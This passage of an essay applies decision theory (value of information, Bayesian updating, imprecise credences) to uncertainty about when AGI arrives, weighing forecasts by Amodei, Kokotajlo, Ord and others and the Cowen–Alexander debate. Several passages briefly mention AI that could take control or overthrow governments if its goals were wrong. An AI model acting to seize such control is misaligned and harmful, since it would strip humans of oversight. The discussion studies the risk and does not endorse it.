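The case also defeats a stronger form of the challenge, which is that a person who is hedging already knows their plan is wrong, because they would drop it whichever date they heard. The rescuers would also drop their plan whichever shaft they heard named. Savage's principle applies when one act is better than the same rival on every answer. It does not imply that an act must lose overall if it loses to a different rival on each answer.

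### What it would be worth to know the date

Decision theorists have a measure of how much a person would gain by learning the truth before choosing. It is the value of perfect information:

VPI = E[max u] − max E[u]

The first term is what the person gets on average if they learn the date and then pick the best act for it. The second is what they get on average from the act that looks best when they don't know the date.

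In the researcher's table, the best act is worth 10 whether AGI comes early or late, so the first term is 10 at any credence. If her credence in early arrival is 10 per cent, her best act without the news is to carry on, which is worth 9, so the news is worth 1. At 50 per cent, her best act is the hedge, which is worth 8, so the news is worth 2. The news is worth 2 at any credence from 20 to 75 per cent. Outside that range, its value shrinks towards zero as she approaches certainty, because she has less to learn. If one unit in the table stands for a month of her work, she should be willing to spend up to a month finding out the date at 10 per cent and up to two months at 50 per cent.

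Information has value only because it can change what someone does. If the same act were best whichever answer were true, learning the answer would be worthless. So when the researcher admits that a reliable report would change her plans, this means the report would be worth having, but it is no criticism of the plans she has without it.

Asking "what would I do if I knew it was three years?" makes a person work out how their options would turn out in that case, which they may never have thought about. Some will find that they would do nothing differently, perhaps because they already enjoy their work and see no way to help. Others will find that carrying on would be a disaster, which lowers the credence in a three-year timeline at which they ought to switch. The question doesn't help them estimate how likely that timeline is.

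### Reports from fallible witnesses

Real forecasts come from people who may be wrong, and Bayes' theorem tells us how much their word should count. Suppose the researcher begins with a credence of 15 per cent in early arrival (how to arrive at such a figure is a separate problem). A witness then tells her that AGI is coming soon. She judges that he would say so 80 per cent of the time if AGI were coming soon and 40 per cent of the time if it weren't. Her new credence should be

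P(early | "soon") = (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.46 ≈ 26 per cent

In a hundred situations like hers, AGI would come early in 15, and the witness would say "soon" in 12 of those. It would come late in the other 85, and he would say "soon" in 34 of those. So he would say "soon" 46 times and be right 12 times.

Before she heard him, her best choice was to continue the book. Her probability is now 26 per cent, above the 20 per cent threshold, so she should switch to the articles. Testimony can therefore change a decision even when the witness gives false alarms 40 per cent of the time.

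Because he is twice as likely to say "soon" if it is true as if it is false (80 per cent against 40), his testimony doubles her odds, from 15:85 to 30:85. If she had started at 10 per cent, the same testimony would have taken her to 18 per cent, and she should have stayed with the book. To take her from 15 per cent to the 75 per cent at which she should sprint, a witness would have to be 17 times as likely to say "soon" when it is true as when it is false, a ratio few AGI forecasters could claim.

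His evidence is also worth much less than perfect information. If he says "soon", she hedges and gets 8. If he doesn't, her credence falls to about 6 per cent and she carries on, with an expected value of 9.4. The average is 8.78, compared with 8.5 if she never asks him, so consulting him is worth 0.28. Perfect information would be worth 1.5.

### The heads of AI companies as witnesses

The forecasts people hear most about come from the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities would arrive within two to three years. That March, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined these partly by intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting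 AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of the forecast, says no other AI company appeared to have an official timeline.

Amodei can see evidence that outsiders can't. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the unreleased models are crucial to this finding, because someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

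Access of this kind should help an insider tell "soon" from "not soon", but it can also mislead. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The 12 and the 1.9 measure different things, since faster staff still have to wait for computers to train the models. Even so, someone who feels 12 times as productive could easily expect AGI sooner than a doubling of the pace would justify.

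Amodei also gains if people believe him. A company that seems close to AGI can more easily raise money and hire staff, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported. This incentive raises the chance that he would say "soon" even if it weren't true. If the calculation puts that chance at 70 per cent instead of 40, his statement raises the researcher's estimate from 15 per cent to only about 17, and she should carry on with her book. She can make this adjustment without thinking he is lying, because people who have built a company around an idea tend to believe in it.

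But in September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* described as extraordinary for a company approaching a share sale. Slowing down costs a company money, so the call is better evidence of what he believes than a forecast that might attract investors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because he wanted his rivals to slow down too.

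Amodei's record is hard to score because his company's date, early 2027, has not passed. In November 2026 human researchers were still in control of Anthropic's work. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, summarised METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. That falls short of a machine that matches Nobel Prize winners at most things, and there is little time left. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whom the METR report alarmed, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so early 2027 looks somewhat too soon even by their standards. But for someone asking in March 2025 whether AGI would arrive within three years, a forecast that proved nine months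 too early would still have been a good guide.

Other technology executives have done much worse. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that Elon Musk predicted fully self-driving Teslas within about a year in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. The commenter suspects that executives keep moving their dates so that the breakthrough is always equally far off. A forecast can stay the same distance away without being mistaken, as the 20-sided die showed, but repeated failures are stronger evidence against it when that distance is short. If Musk had meant that success within the year had an even chance each time, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand. Someone who says "next year" whatever the state of the technology has a likelihood ratio of one, so his forecast should not change anyone's credence.

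By that standard, a forecaster who sometimes revises a date deserves more attention. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, changed his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn of 2024 to "probably three to five years away" in January 2025. In those months, companies had begun to succeed in training models to reason step by step, so he may have been responding to evidence, though he may also have been responding to what his competitors were saying.

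This makes it difficult to combine the testimony of several leaders. If two leaders each doubled the researcher's odds independently, she would go from 15 per cent to 41 per cent. If both rely on the same test results and have the same reasons to sound confident, the second adds very little. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* advises treating predictions from inside the companies with some scepticism, but notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, both think superintelligence could come in as little as five years. They have less to gain from saying so, although they read the same research papers as everyone else. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would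 exist within a year if nobody slows down. If the researcher adopted his figure outright and added nothing for the following two years, she would still be in the range where she should hedge.

The wording of forecasts can also mislead. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* says one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as soon as 2027. "As soon as" gives the early end of a range, so a listener who remembers this as a prediction for 2027 has mistaken the early end for the median.

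Bets are a poor way to test whether a forecaster who expects AGI soon is sincere. A reader of Jurkovic's guide offered him a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by the middle of 2029, his median estimate. Jurkovic declined because he didn't know whether people would be alive to collect, whether money would still be worth anything or whether anyone would honour the agreement. Those are sensible reasons if he believes his forecast, so we can't infer much about his sincerity from his refusal.

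### Testimony that a person already expects

The researcher thinks there is a 46 per cent chance that her witness will say "soon", which would raise her credence to 26.1 per cent, and a 54 per cent chance that he won't, which would lower it to 5.6 per cent. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.46 × 26.1 + 0.54 × 5.6, which is 15 per cent, the credence she started with. The same holds for any witness, because someone whose credences are consistent can't expect to be more convinced tomorrow than they are today.

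News a person fully expects should therefore already be part of what they believe. Suppose the researcher is 90 per cent sure that the next independent report from inside an AI company will find that progress is speeding up. She says such a report would raise her credence in early arrival to 30 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 5. Then her credence today must be 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5, or 27.5 per cent. If she claims it is 15, she contradicts herself. Since 27.5 is above her threshold of 20, she should already have put the book aside.

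The challenge succeeds in this case. The researcher ought to act now because she expects the report. The fact that the report would change her mind would not have been reason enough on its own.

Zvi criticizes people who changed their timelines dramatically after METR's report. He asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, so he thinks anyone who made a major update in November had made a mistake earlier. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

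The complaint is fair only to people who expected the report, and many well-informed people did not. Zvi himself notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress accelerating as it did at about 4 per cent. Someone who gives a report a 4 per cent chance of appearing can consistently change their view a lot when it appears. Their earlier forecast may have been poor, but that is a different fault from putting off an update they knew was coming.

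Six weeks before METR's report, the document that accompanied Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The same claim should change people's views more when METR makes it, because METR has less to gain from such a finding and is therefore less likely to report an acceleration that isn't there. But METR was not fully independent, since Anthropic supplied the data and redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

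Amodei's forecast has been public since early 2025, and most people who think about AI timelines have heard it many times. They should already have adjusted their estimates for it once, by however much they trust his judgment. Hearing him repeat it gives them almost no reason to adjust them again. They would have good reason to if he withdrew it, just as the researcher who was 90 per cent sure that a report would find acceleration would have to drop from 27.5 per cent to 5 per cent if it found none.

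## Tyler Cowen's agnosticism and Scott Alexander's reply

The researcher with the housing book could weigh her witnesses only because she began with a credence of 15 per cent. Some people think nobody is entitled to a figure on questions like this. The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known case for that view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He was writing about whether AI will destroy humanity, so he and his critics disagree about the outcome of AI rather than its date. He is hardly agnostic about the date, since he calls AI a transformational advance and expects the upheaval "probably pretty soon".

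### What Cowen is agnostic about

Cowen writes that most living Americans have known only a world in which their country was dominant and technology never changed radically. He thinks AI is about to bring radical technological change. He compares it to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw these effects, and nobody foresaw what fire or fossil fuels would lead to. Cowen thinks people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but not the medium-term or long-term ones.

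He infers that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone. "All the possibilities are distant", he writes, meaning improbable rather than far off in time. He also distrusts how people reach gloomy conclusions, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a transformed society would function, and so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimists. He still supports technical work on AI safety and has funded some of it.

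None of this settles whether to go ahead, and Cowen raises the obvious objection himself by asking who would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is impossible because the calm of recent decades will end whatever people do, so they should ask what they can get in exchange. In his view, AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other threats to humanity's survival and a longer period of American leadership. If America waits, China may get there first, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement when countries cannot even revive the World Trade Organization. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

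Cowen also predicts in the same post that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. This is the kind of long-range forecast about a radical technology that he says nobody can make. He could defend it as a generalisation from earlier inventions, but that would rely on his judgment about which earlier events AI resembles. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* also quotes him as having "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, and an essay by Cowen and Balwit (2025), *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, appeared under the promise of an unprecedented age of flourishing. If he thinks flourishing is likely and extinction is a remote possibility, he is not agnostic between them.

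### Which steps apply to the date

People who are unsure when AGI will arrive could adopt Cowen's premise about prediction almost unchanged, but his inference from it is less useful to them. Any given year may well be an unlikely date for AGI, but small yearly chances add up over a decade. Cowen's conclusion about extinction has the same weakness, because twenty separate routes to extinction with a 1 per cent chance each would add up to 20 per cent.

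Cowen treats the claim that upheaval is coming anyway as a reason for developers to proceed. It is also a reason for someone choosing a career to prepare, because it means that AI will disrupt her plans whether or not she approves of it. Cowen himself says that hardly anyone is ready. A reader who cites his agnosticism to defend carrying on as before is ignoring his forecast of upheaval.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

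Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. He describes the fallacy as arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He says that people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, treating an unknown date as a distant one, and that AI then advanced faster than most of them expected.

Alexander was unsure what the strongest version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three, testing them on the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Perhaps Cowen means that inventions have almost never threatened to kill everyone, and that nobody has strong enough evidence to raise that low starting probability. But there is no track record for alien starships, and with AI people can choose which track record to use. Humanity has survived a hundred major inventions, but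 by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has arisen from its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution and replaced it each time. Choosing between these comparisons takes as much argument as the original question.

Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or might want to buy uranium. But these possibilities need not be equally likely, so counting them doesn't give the chance that the aliens kill us. If it did, a list of a hundred would put that chance at 1 per cent, and anyone could halve it by thinking of a hundred more. Finally, Cowen may mean that we should treat a danger as unreal until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to the early days of Covid, when, he says, doctors relaxed because no studies had shown that the virus spread between people.

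Alexander estimates a 33 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, and he asks what number Cowen means by a "distant possibility". The question is fair, since 1 per cent and 33 per cent could justify very different policies. Alexander also says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, but this rule does not work for dates. It gives 50 per cent each to "AGI will arrive in 2030", "in 2031" and "in 2032", which adds up to 150 per cent. It also gives 50 per cent to both "within five years" and "within ten years", which implies that AGI cannot arrive between five and ten years from now. Anyone who sees how these statements are related is no longer totally uncertain about them, and must decide how to divide the probability among the dates.

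### Does ignorance favour the pessimist?

Zvi Mowshowitz also replied to Cowen, almost line by line. He agrees with Cowen about nearly every earlier technology and about the AI systems of early 2023. He disagrees about machines more intelligent than people, which he expects to take control of the future unless something prevents it. He says this prediction doesn't depend on any detailed story, just as someone in the early Industrial Revolution could have predicted, without knowing how it would happen, that industrial powers would dominate the others.

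Mowshowitz argues that true agnosticism should make people more worried, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most goals a mind could have, leave no room for humans or anything they value. A good outcome is then the special case that needs explaining. This reverses Cowen's argument, but it has the same weakness that Alexander found in the list of alien stories, which is that the possibilities are not equally likely. Developers are trying to build machines with some goals and not others. Mowshowitz has reasons for thinking they will fail, and those reasons are evidence about AI. He needs that evidence because counting possibilities does not show that a bad outcome is likely.

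In the plane example, Alexander would refuse to board even if he were 90 per cent confident of a safe landing, and if everyone had to fly eventually, he would spend the time before departure working on safety. He also considers what would follow if Cowen were right about China. He supposes, without endorsing the figures, that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of dying out if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 per cent chance if China builds it. He argues that going ahead could then be the right choice, but only with a heavy heart, and that nobody should treat the 50 per cent risk as nearly zero just because it is hard to estimate.

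### The case for going ahead without a probability

Cowen called Alexander's summary a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that all this is happening anyway. He said AI products were already popular, held by several institutions, cheap to run, and useful to armies and businesses, and that almost nobody in Washington was panicking.

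Under the threshold formula, whether a worldwide halt is worth attempting depends partly on how likely it is to hold. Suppose that the attempt loses 1 unit of value whatever happens, and that a halt that held would gain 10 units if AI would otherwise be disastrous. If the halt is certain to hold, the calculation is the same as for the umbrella, and the attempt is worth making when the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If the halt has a one in five chance of holding, the net gain in the bad case is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and the threshold is 50 per cent. At one in ten, the net gain is zero even if disaster is certain.

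So Cowen could recommend going ahead without saying how likely disaster is. He would need to be confident that a halt would fail. That is a political forecast, though perhaps one short-term enough for him to allow. Mowshowitz objects that dismissing an agreement in advance makes the race faster and an agreement less likely. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is more than Cowen expected but much less than a halt.

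A halt might also do substantial harm. Cowen (2023), describing his conversation with the economist Russ Roberts in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, argued that worried people were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. If these losses raise the harm of the attempt from 1 to 4, the threshold for a halt that is certain to hold rises from 10 per cent to 40, which strengthens his case considerably. His point that the risk is "far from certain" adds little, because the eruption in Ord's volcano example is also far from certain, with a one in five chance.

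In his reply, Cowen also appeals to Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered through a society, and to Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. The record of long-range prediction gives him some support. Leopold Aschenbrenner answers on his blog, For Our Posterity, that Cowen had also called recent progress in AI unpredictable, but that some of the people building AI had predicted it correctly. They may have been the lucky ones among many forecasters, and it is easier to predict what a machine will be able to do than how a society will use it. Still, a poor forecasting record is as much a reason to doubt confident optimists as confident pessimists.

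### Declining to judge and declining to choose

The philosopher William James argued in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that refusing to judge does not always let a person avoid a choice. He called an option forced when there is no way of not choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because a person can stay at home, but the choice between accepting a particular truth and going without it is. In James's example, a man who puts off proposing until he is sure that his beloved will prove an angel loses her just as he would by marrying someone else.

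The researcher has to spend next year on something, even if she declines to say how likely early AGI is. If AGI comes early, the book fails just as badly whether she had no opinion or confidently expected a late date. Cowen relies on the same idea when he says that stasis is no longer available. James used forced options to defend a right to religious belief where evidence could not decide the matter, so he would not have said that the agnostic must change her plans, only that keeping them also has consequences.

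She might still ask what state of mind she is in if she has no single credence. Philosophers often represent this state as a range of credences. Alan Hájek's *Agnosticism meets bayesianism* (1998) discusses how agnosticism fits a theory that treats beliefs as probabilities. Jane Friedman's *Suspended Judgment* cites him on the disputed question of whether someone who suspends judgment on a claim must also suspend judgment on its denial. If so, a person who is agnostic about whether AGI will come within three years must be equally agnostic about whether it won't. A range of 0 to 60 per cent for AGI coming within three years implies a range of 40 to 100 per cent for it not doing so, which allows certainty that it won't come in that time but rules out certainty that it will.

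A lower bound of zero causes more problems, because no evidence can raise it. *Vague Probabilities vs. Pascal's Wager* describes Hájek's "skeptical agnostic", whose range for God's existence begins at zero and who can therefore never come to believe. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds, so odds of zero stay at zero. Suppose that three independent witnesses each double the odds of early AGI. A range of 5 to 60 per cent becomes roughly 30 to 92 per cent, all of it above the 20 per cent at which the researcher should stop working on her book. A range of 0 to 60 per cent becomes 0 to 92 per cent, and it would still extend below 20 per cent however many more witnesses there were.

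In *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, Hájek and Smithson (2012) recommend a lower limit of zero for the probability of ending up in the Pasadena game, an imaginary gamble whose expected value is undefined. Any positive probability of playing would make the expected value of every option that might lead to the game undefined too. The lower limit of zero lets a person still decide, and an upper limit above zero keeps her open-minded about the possibility of playing. None of the researcher's options has payoffs of that kind, so this argument doesn't justify a lower limit of zero in her case.

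### Choosing with a credence of 5 to 60 per cent

Suppose, then, that she thinks the chance of AGI within three years is anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent and will not be more precise. On the payoffs she used for her three options, the expected values at the two ends are:

| Act | At 5 per cent | At 60 per cent | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 9.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sprint | 2.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
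| Hedge | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, suggests treating a vague opinion as many precise opinions held by the same person. A conclusion is secure if it follows from all of them, as taking the umbrella did whether the chance of rain was 30 or 70 per cent. With a range of 5 to 60 per cent for early AGI, different figures support different decisions, and she needs a rule for choosing among them.

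A permissive rule allows any act that is best on at least one figure in the range. She may carry on, which is best at 5 per cent, or hedge, which is best at every figure from 20 to 60. She may not sprint, because that is best only above 75. Under a stricter rule, often called maximin expected utility, she must choose the act whose lowest expected value across the range is highest, which is the hedge, with a minimum of 8.

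The stricter rule is sometimes less cautious than it seems. If her articles were worth only 3 at any date, their worst value would be below the book's, and the rule would favour carrying on. It also uses only the least favourable figure for each act, so carrying on scores 4 whether the range is 5 to 60 per cent or 59 to 60, although the first range gives her much more reason to hope that the book will succeed.

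### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would always have a precise credence instead of such a range. He concedes that ranges are appealing in some cases. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, nobody seems to have grounds for a precise credence that the next object will be toothpaste.

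He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on a claim such as rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5, so refusing both is foolish. The first bet is worth taking if the claim is less than 60 per cent likely, and the second if it is more than 40 per cent likely, so nobody with a precise credence should refuse both. But the permissive rule lets someone whose credence ranges from 10 to 80 per cent refuse each bet when it comes, even though she knew about both from the start.

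People do something similar with AGI. Someone may never begin a long project because AGI might come soon, and never prepare for AGI because it might come late. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but together they can leave her worse off than if she had done both, no matter when AGI arrives.

Elga considers several repairs. A person could bet according to the midpoint of her range, which is 45 per cent for a range of 10 to 80. She would then value a ticket paying $100 at exactly $45, even though she thought her evidence couldn't support that precision. Or her choices could narrow her range, but then deciding to wear a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain. Or she could refuse the first bet and plan to take the second. Elga replies that a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the second bet differently because she refused the first.

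He first thought the maximin rule also allowed people to refuse both bets, but withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the rule and looks ahead sees that if she takes the first bet, she will want the second too, and the two together guarantee her $5. If she refuses the first, she will also refuse the second and gain nothing, so she takes both.

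The rule can also, oddly, require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $6 on heads and loses $5 on tails, so it is worth 50 cents on average. Before deciding whether to take it, the researcher can hear from a perfectly reliable informant whether it is true that the coin landed heads if and only if AGI will come early. If the informant says yes, her credence in heads widens to match her credence in early AGI, which is 5 to 60 per cent. If the informant says no, it becomes 40 to 95 per cent. Either way, the bet loses money on average at the low end of the range, so she turns it down. Under the rule, she should therefore pay up to 50 cents not to hear the answer.

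Bradley and Steele (2014), who also defend imprecision, argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. For instance, a person who knows that both bets are coming might treat them as one choice. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, Jake Chandler also challenges Elga and notes that theories with precise credences have serious difficulties handling agnosticism.

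Even if Elga is right, his conclusion helps the researcher less than she might expect. It is about perfectly rational people, not those with limited time and patience. He also does not claim that the evidence allows only one precise credence. If the evidence allows both 5 per cent and 60 per cent, she could adopt either, and her choice between the book and the articles would depend on which she adopted.

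### Which act is the default?

When people run out of reasons for a decision, most keep doing what they were already doing. Elga quotes John Maynard Keynes on the impossibility of calculating such things as the price of copper twenty years ahead. Keynes observed that people have to act anyway, and that they do so largely by assuming things will go on as they are.

There are often good reasons to prefer an existing plan, but they belong in the payoffs. The researcher would lose contacts and expertise in housing by leaving, and she may have promised her publisher a manuscript. If she counts these as benefits of finishing the book and then favors the book again because it is the default, she counts them twice. She can test for this by imagining that she already writes the articles and is asked to give them up for a long book on housing. If she would refuse, with the same credences and after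 allowing for what she would lose by switching, then habit is keeping her at the book.

Cowen and Mowshowitz have a similar disagreement about the default for society. Cowen regards continued invention as normal and a halt as the drastic step, while Mowshowitz thinks the drastic step is building something more intelligent than ourselves. The claim that nobody can predict the outcome does not settle which of them has the burden of proof.

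The permissive rule doesn't settle the question either. It lets the researcher carry on with a range of 5 to 60 per cent, but it would also let a colleague with the same range and payoffs give up her book to write articles on AI, and neither could call the other unreasonable. That is too weak for Cowen, who wants to say that we *should* take the plunge. To justify that, he has to add that a halt would fail, that it would have serious downsides or that AI will probably turn out well, and his critics can dispute each of these claims about the future.

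The researcher only has to accept that the chance of AGI within three years is below 20 per cent. Given her payoffs, that is enough to justify continuing the book, even if she can't be more precise. If she won't accept even that, the permissive rule still allows her to continue, but she then has to explain why she prefers it to a rule that would require her to hedge. "Nobody knows" doesn't explain her preference, because it is equally true for the colleague who changed her plans.

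## Toby Ord's case for a wide spread of arrival dates

The housing researcher's choice depends on whether AGI has more or less than a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years, and she can't work that out from "nobody knows". Toby Ord, in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, also starts by admitting that nobody knows, but he then gives probabilities. He decides which event matters for people's plans, treats disagreement among informed people as a reason to spread credence over many dates, and asks what to do given all of those dates at once.

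### A deadline for plans

Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud, for instance by bringing ropes, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they enter it. The concept of a cloud is less useful once they are in thin mist, and Ord thinks AI has reached that stage. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but he finds the question debatable.

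Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he treats as the deadline for most plans. His examples are AI that causes mass unemployment, AI that doubles the rate of technological progress, and AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong. Critics replied that these are separate events and might be years apart. They suggested that language models and good robots might do most routine jobs but be too weak at original thinking to seize power. Another reader doubted that this could last, because AI that capable would also do AI research, perhaps a hundred times faster than people do, and much more powerful systems would soon follow.

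Ord concedes that the milestone is vague but sees no precise one that would serve the same purpose. If he forecast when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how far that date falls from the real deadline. Forecasters would also have trouble with the last 1 per cent, which might include jobs reserved for humans for legal reasons.

A person using Ord's approach can choose whichever event would spoil her plan. For the researcher, that might be mass unemployment, which would change which housing policies are good even if no AI could take over. Her deadline may therefore be earlier than Ord's.

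### Ord's dates and Kokotajlo's

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. This leaves a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within three years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century. If the researcher adopted his figures, she would carry on with her book.

Ord compares his forecast with that of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is well known for expecting AGI soon. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord splits this forecast by American presidential term, with 28 per cent on the current term, 35 on the next, 13 on the one after that, and 24 on all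 later terms. The next term is the most likely, but anyone who planned only for that term would ignore nearly two-thirds of Kokotajlo's credence.

Part of the gap between the two medians comes from their different milestones. In an interview in July 2026, Ord compared a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who would still have to apply for entry-level jobs. He guessed that it might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. He also expects obstacles to progress, because spending on computing can't keep growing tenfold and recent training methods work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Those methods are less suited to a job like running a café, since an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn it.

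Ord warns that if forecasters name a single year, people will call them discredited when it passes. This happened to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) before their year had arrived. Their *AI 2027* tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that they didn't know exactly when AGI would come, and that 2027 had been their most likely year, with medians somewhat later. After Kokotajlo moved his forecast back, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". That doesn't follow from a later median, and in the forecast Ord reports, Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in that term.

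Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. By August his median was November 2027, with an 80 per cent interval from January 2027 to April 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Eli Lifland's interval for the same milestone ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

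Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, well above the 27 per cent in the forecast that Ord reports. If the researcher adopted these figures, she would have to put the book aside.

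The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a person making plans has to allow for a slowdown. If she accepts a 50 per cent chance of early arrival without a slowdown, and a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out, her credence in early arrival is 0.7 × 50 per cent, or 35 per cent, which is still above her threshold.

Zvi, who shares the group's alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He points out that when progress is accelerating, a small change in the acceleration can shift arrival dates a great deal, which is a reason to keep a wide spread of dates even after a report as striking as METR's.

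### The range of forecasts in 2026

Ord reports that people across the range of views now expect AGI sooner than they used to. Those with long timelines once saw no sign of AGI within 30 years, and many of them now say 10 or 20. One of them, Ord says, is Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for the automation of all remote work is 2045. Within five years, the average expected wait on Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, fell from about 50 years to about five.

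The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI demandingly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' figures together imply only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so without the condition that it arrives by 2100, their median date would be later.

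| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", a stricter test | October 2032 |
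| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

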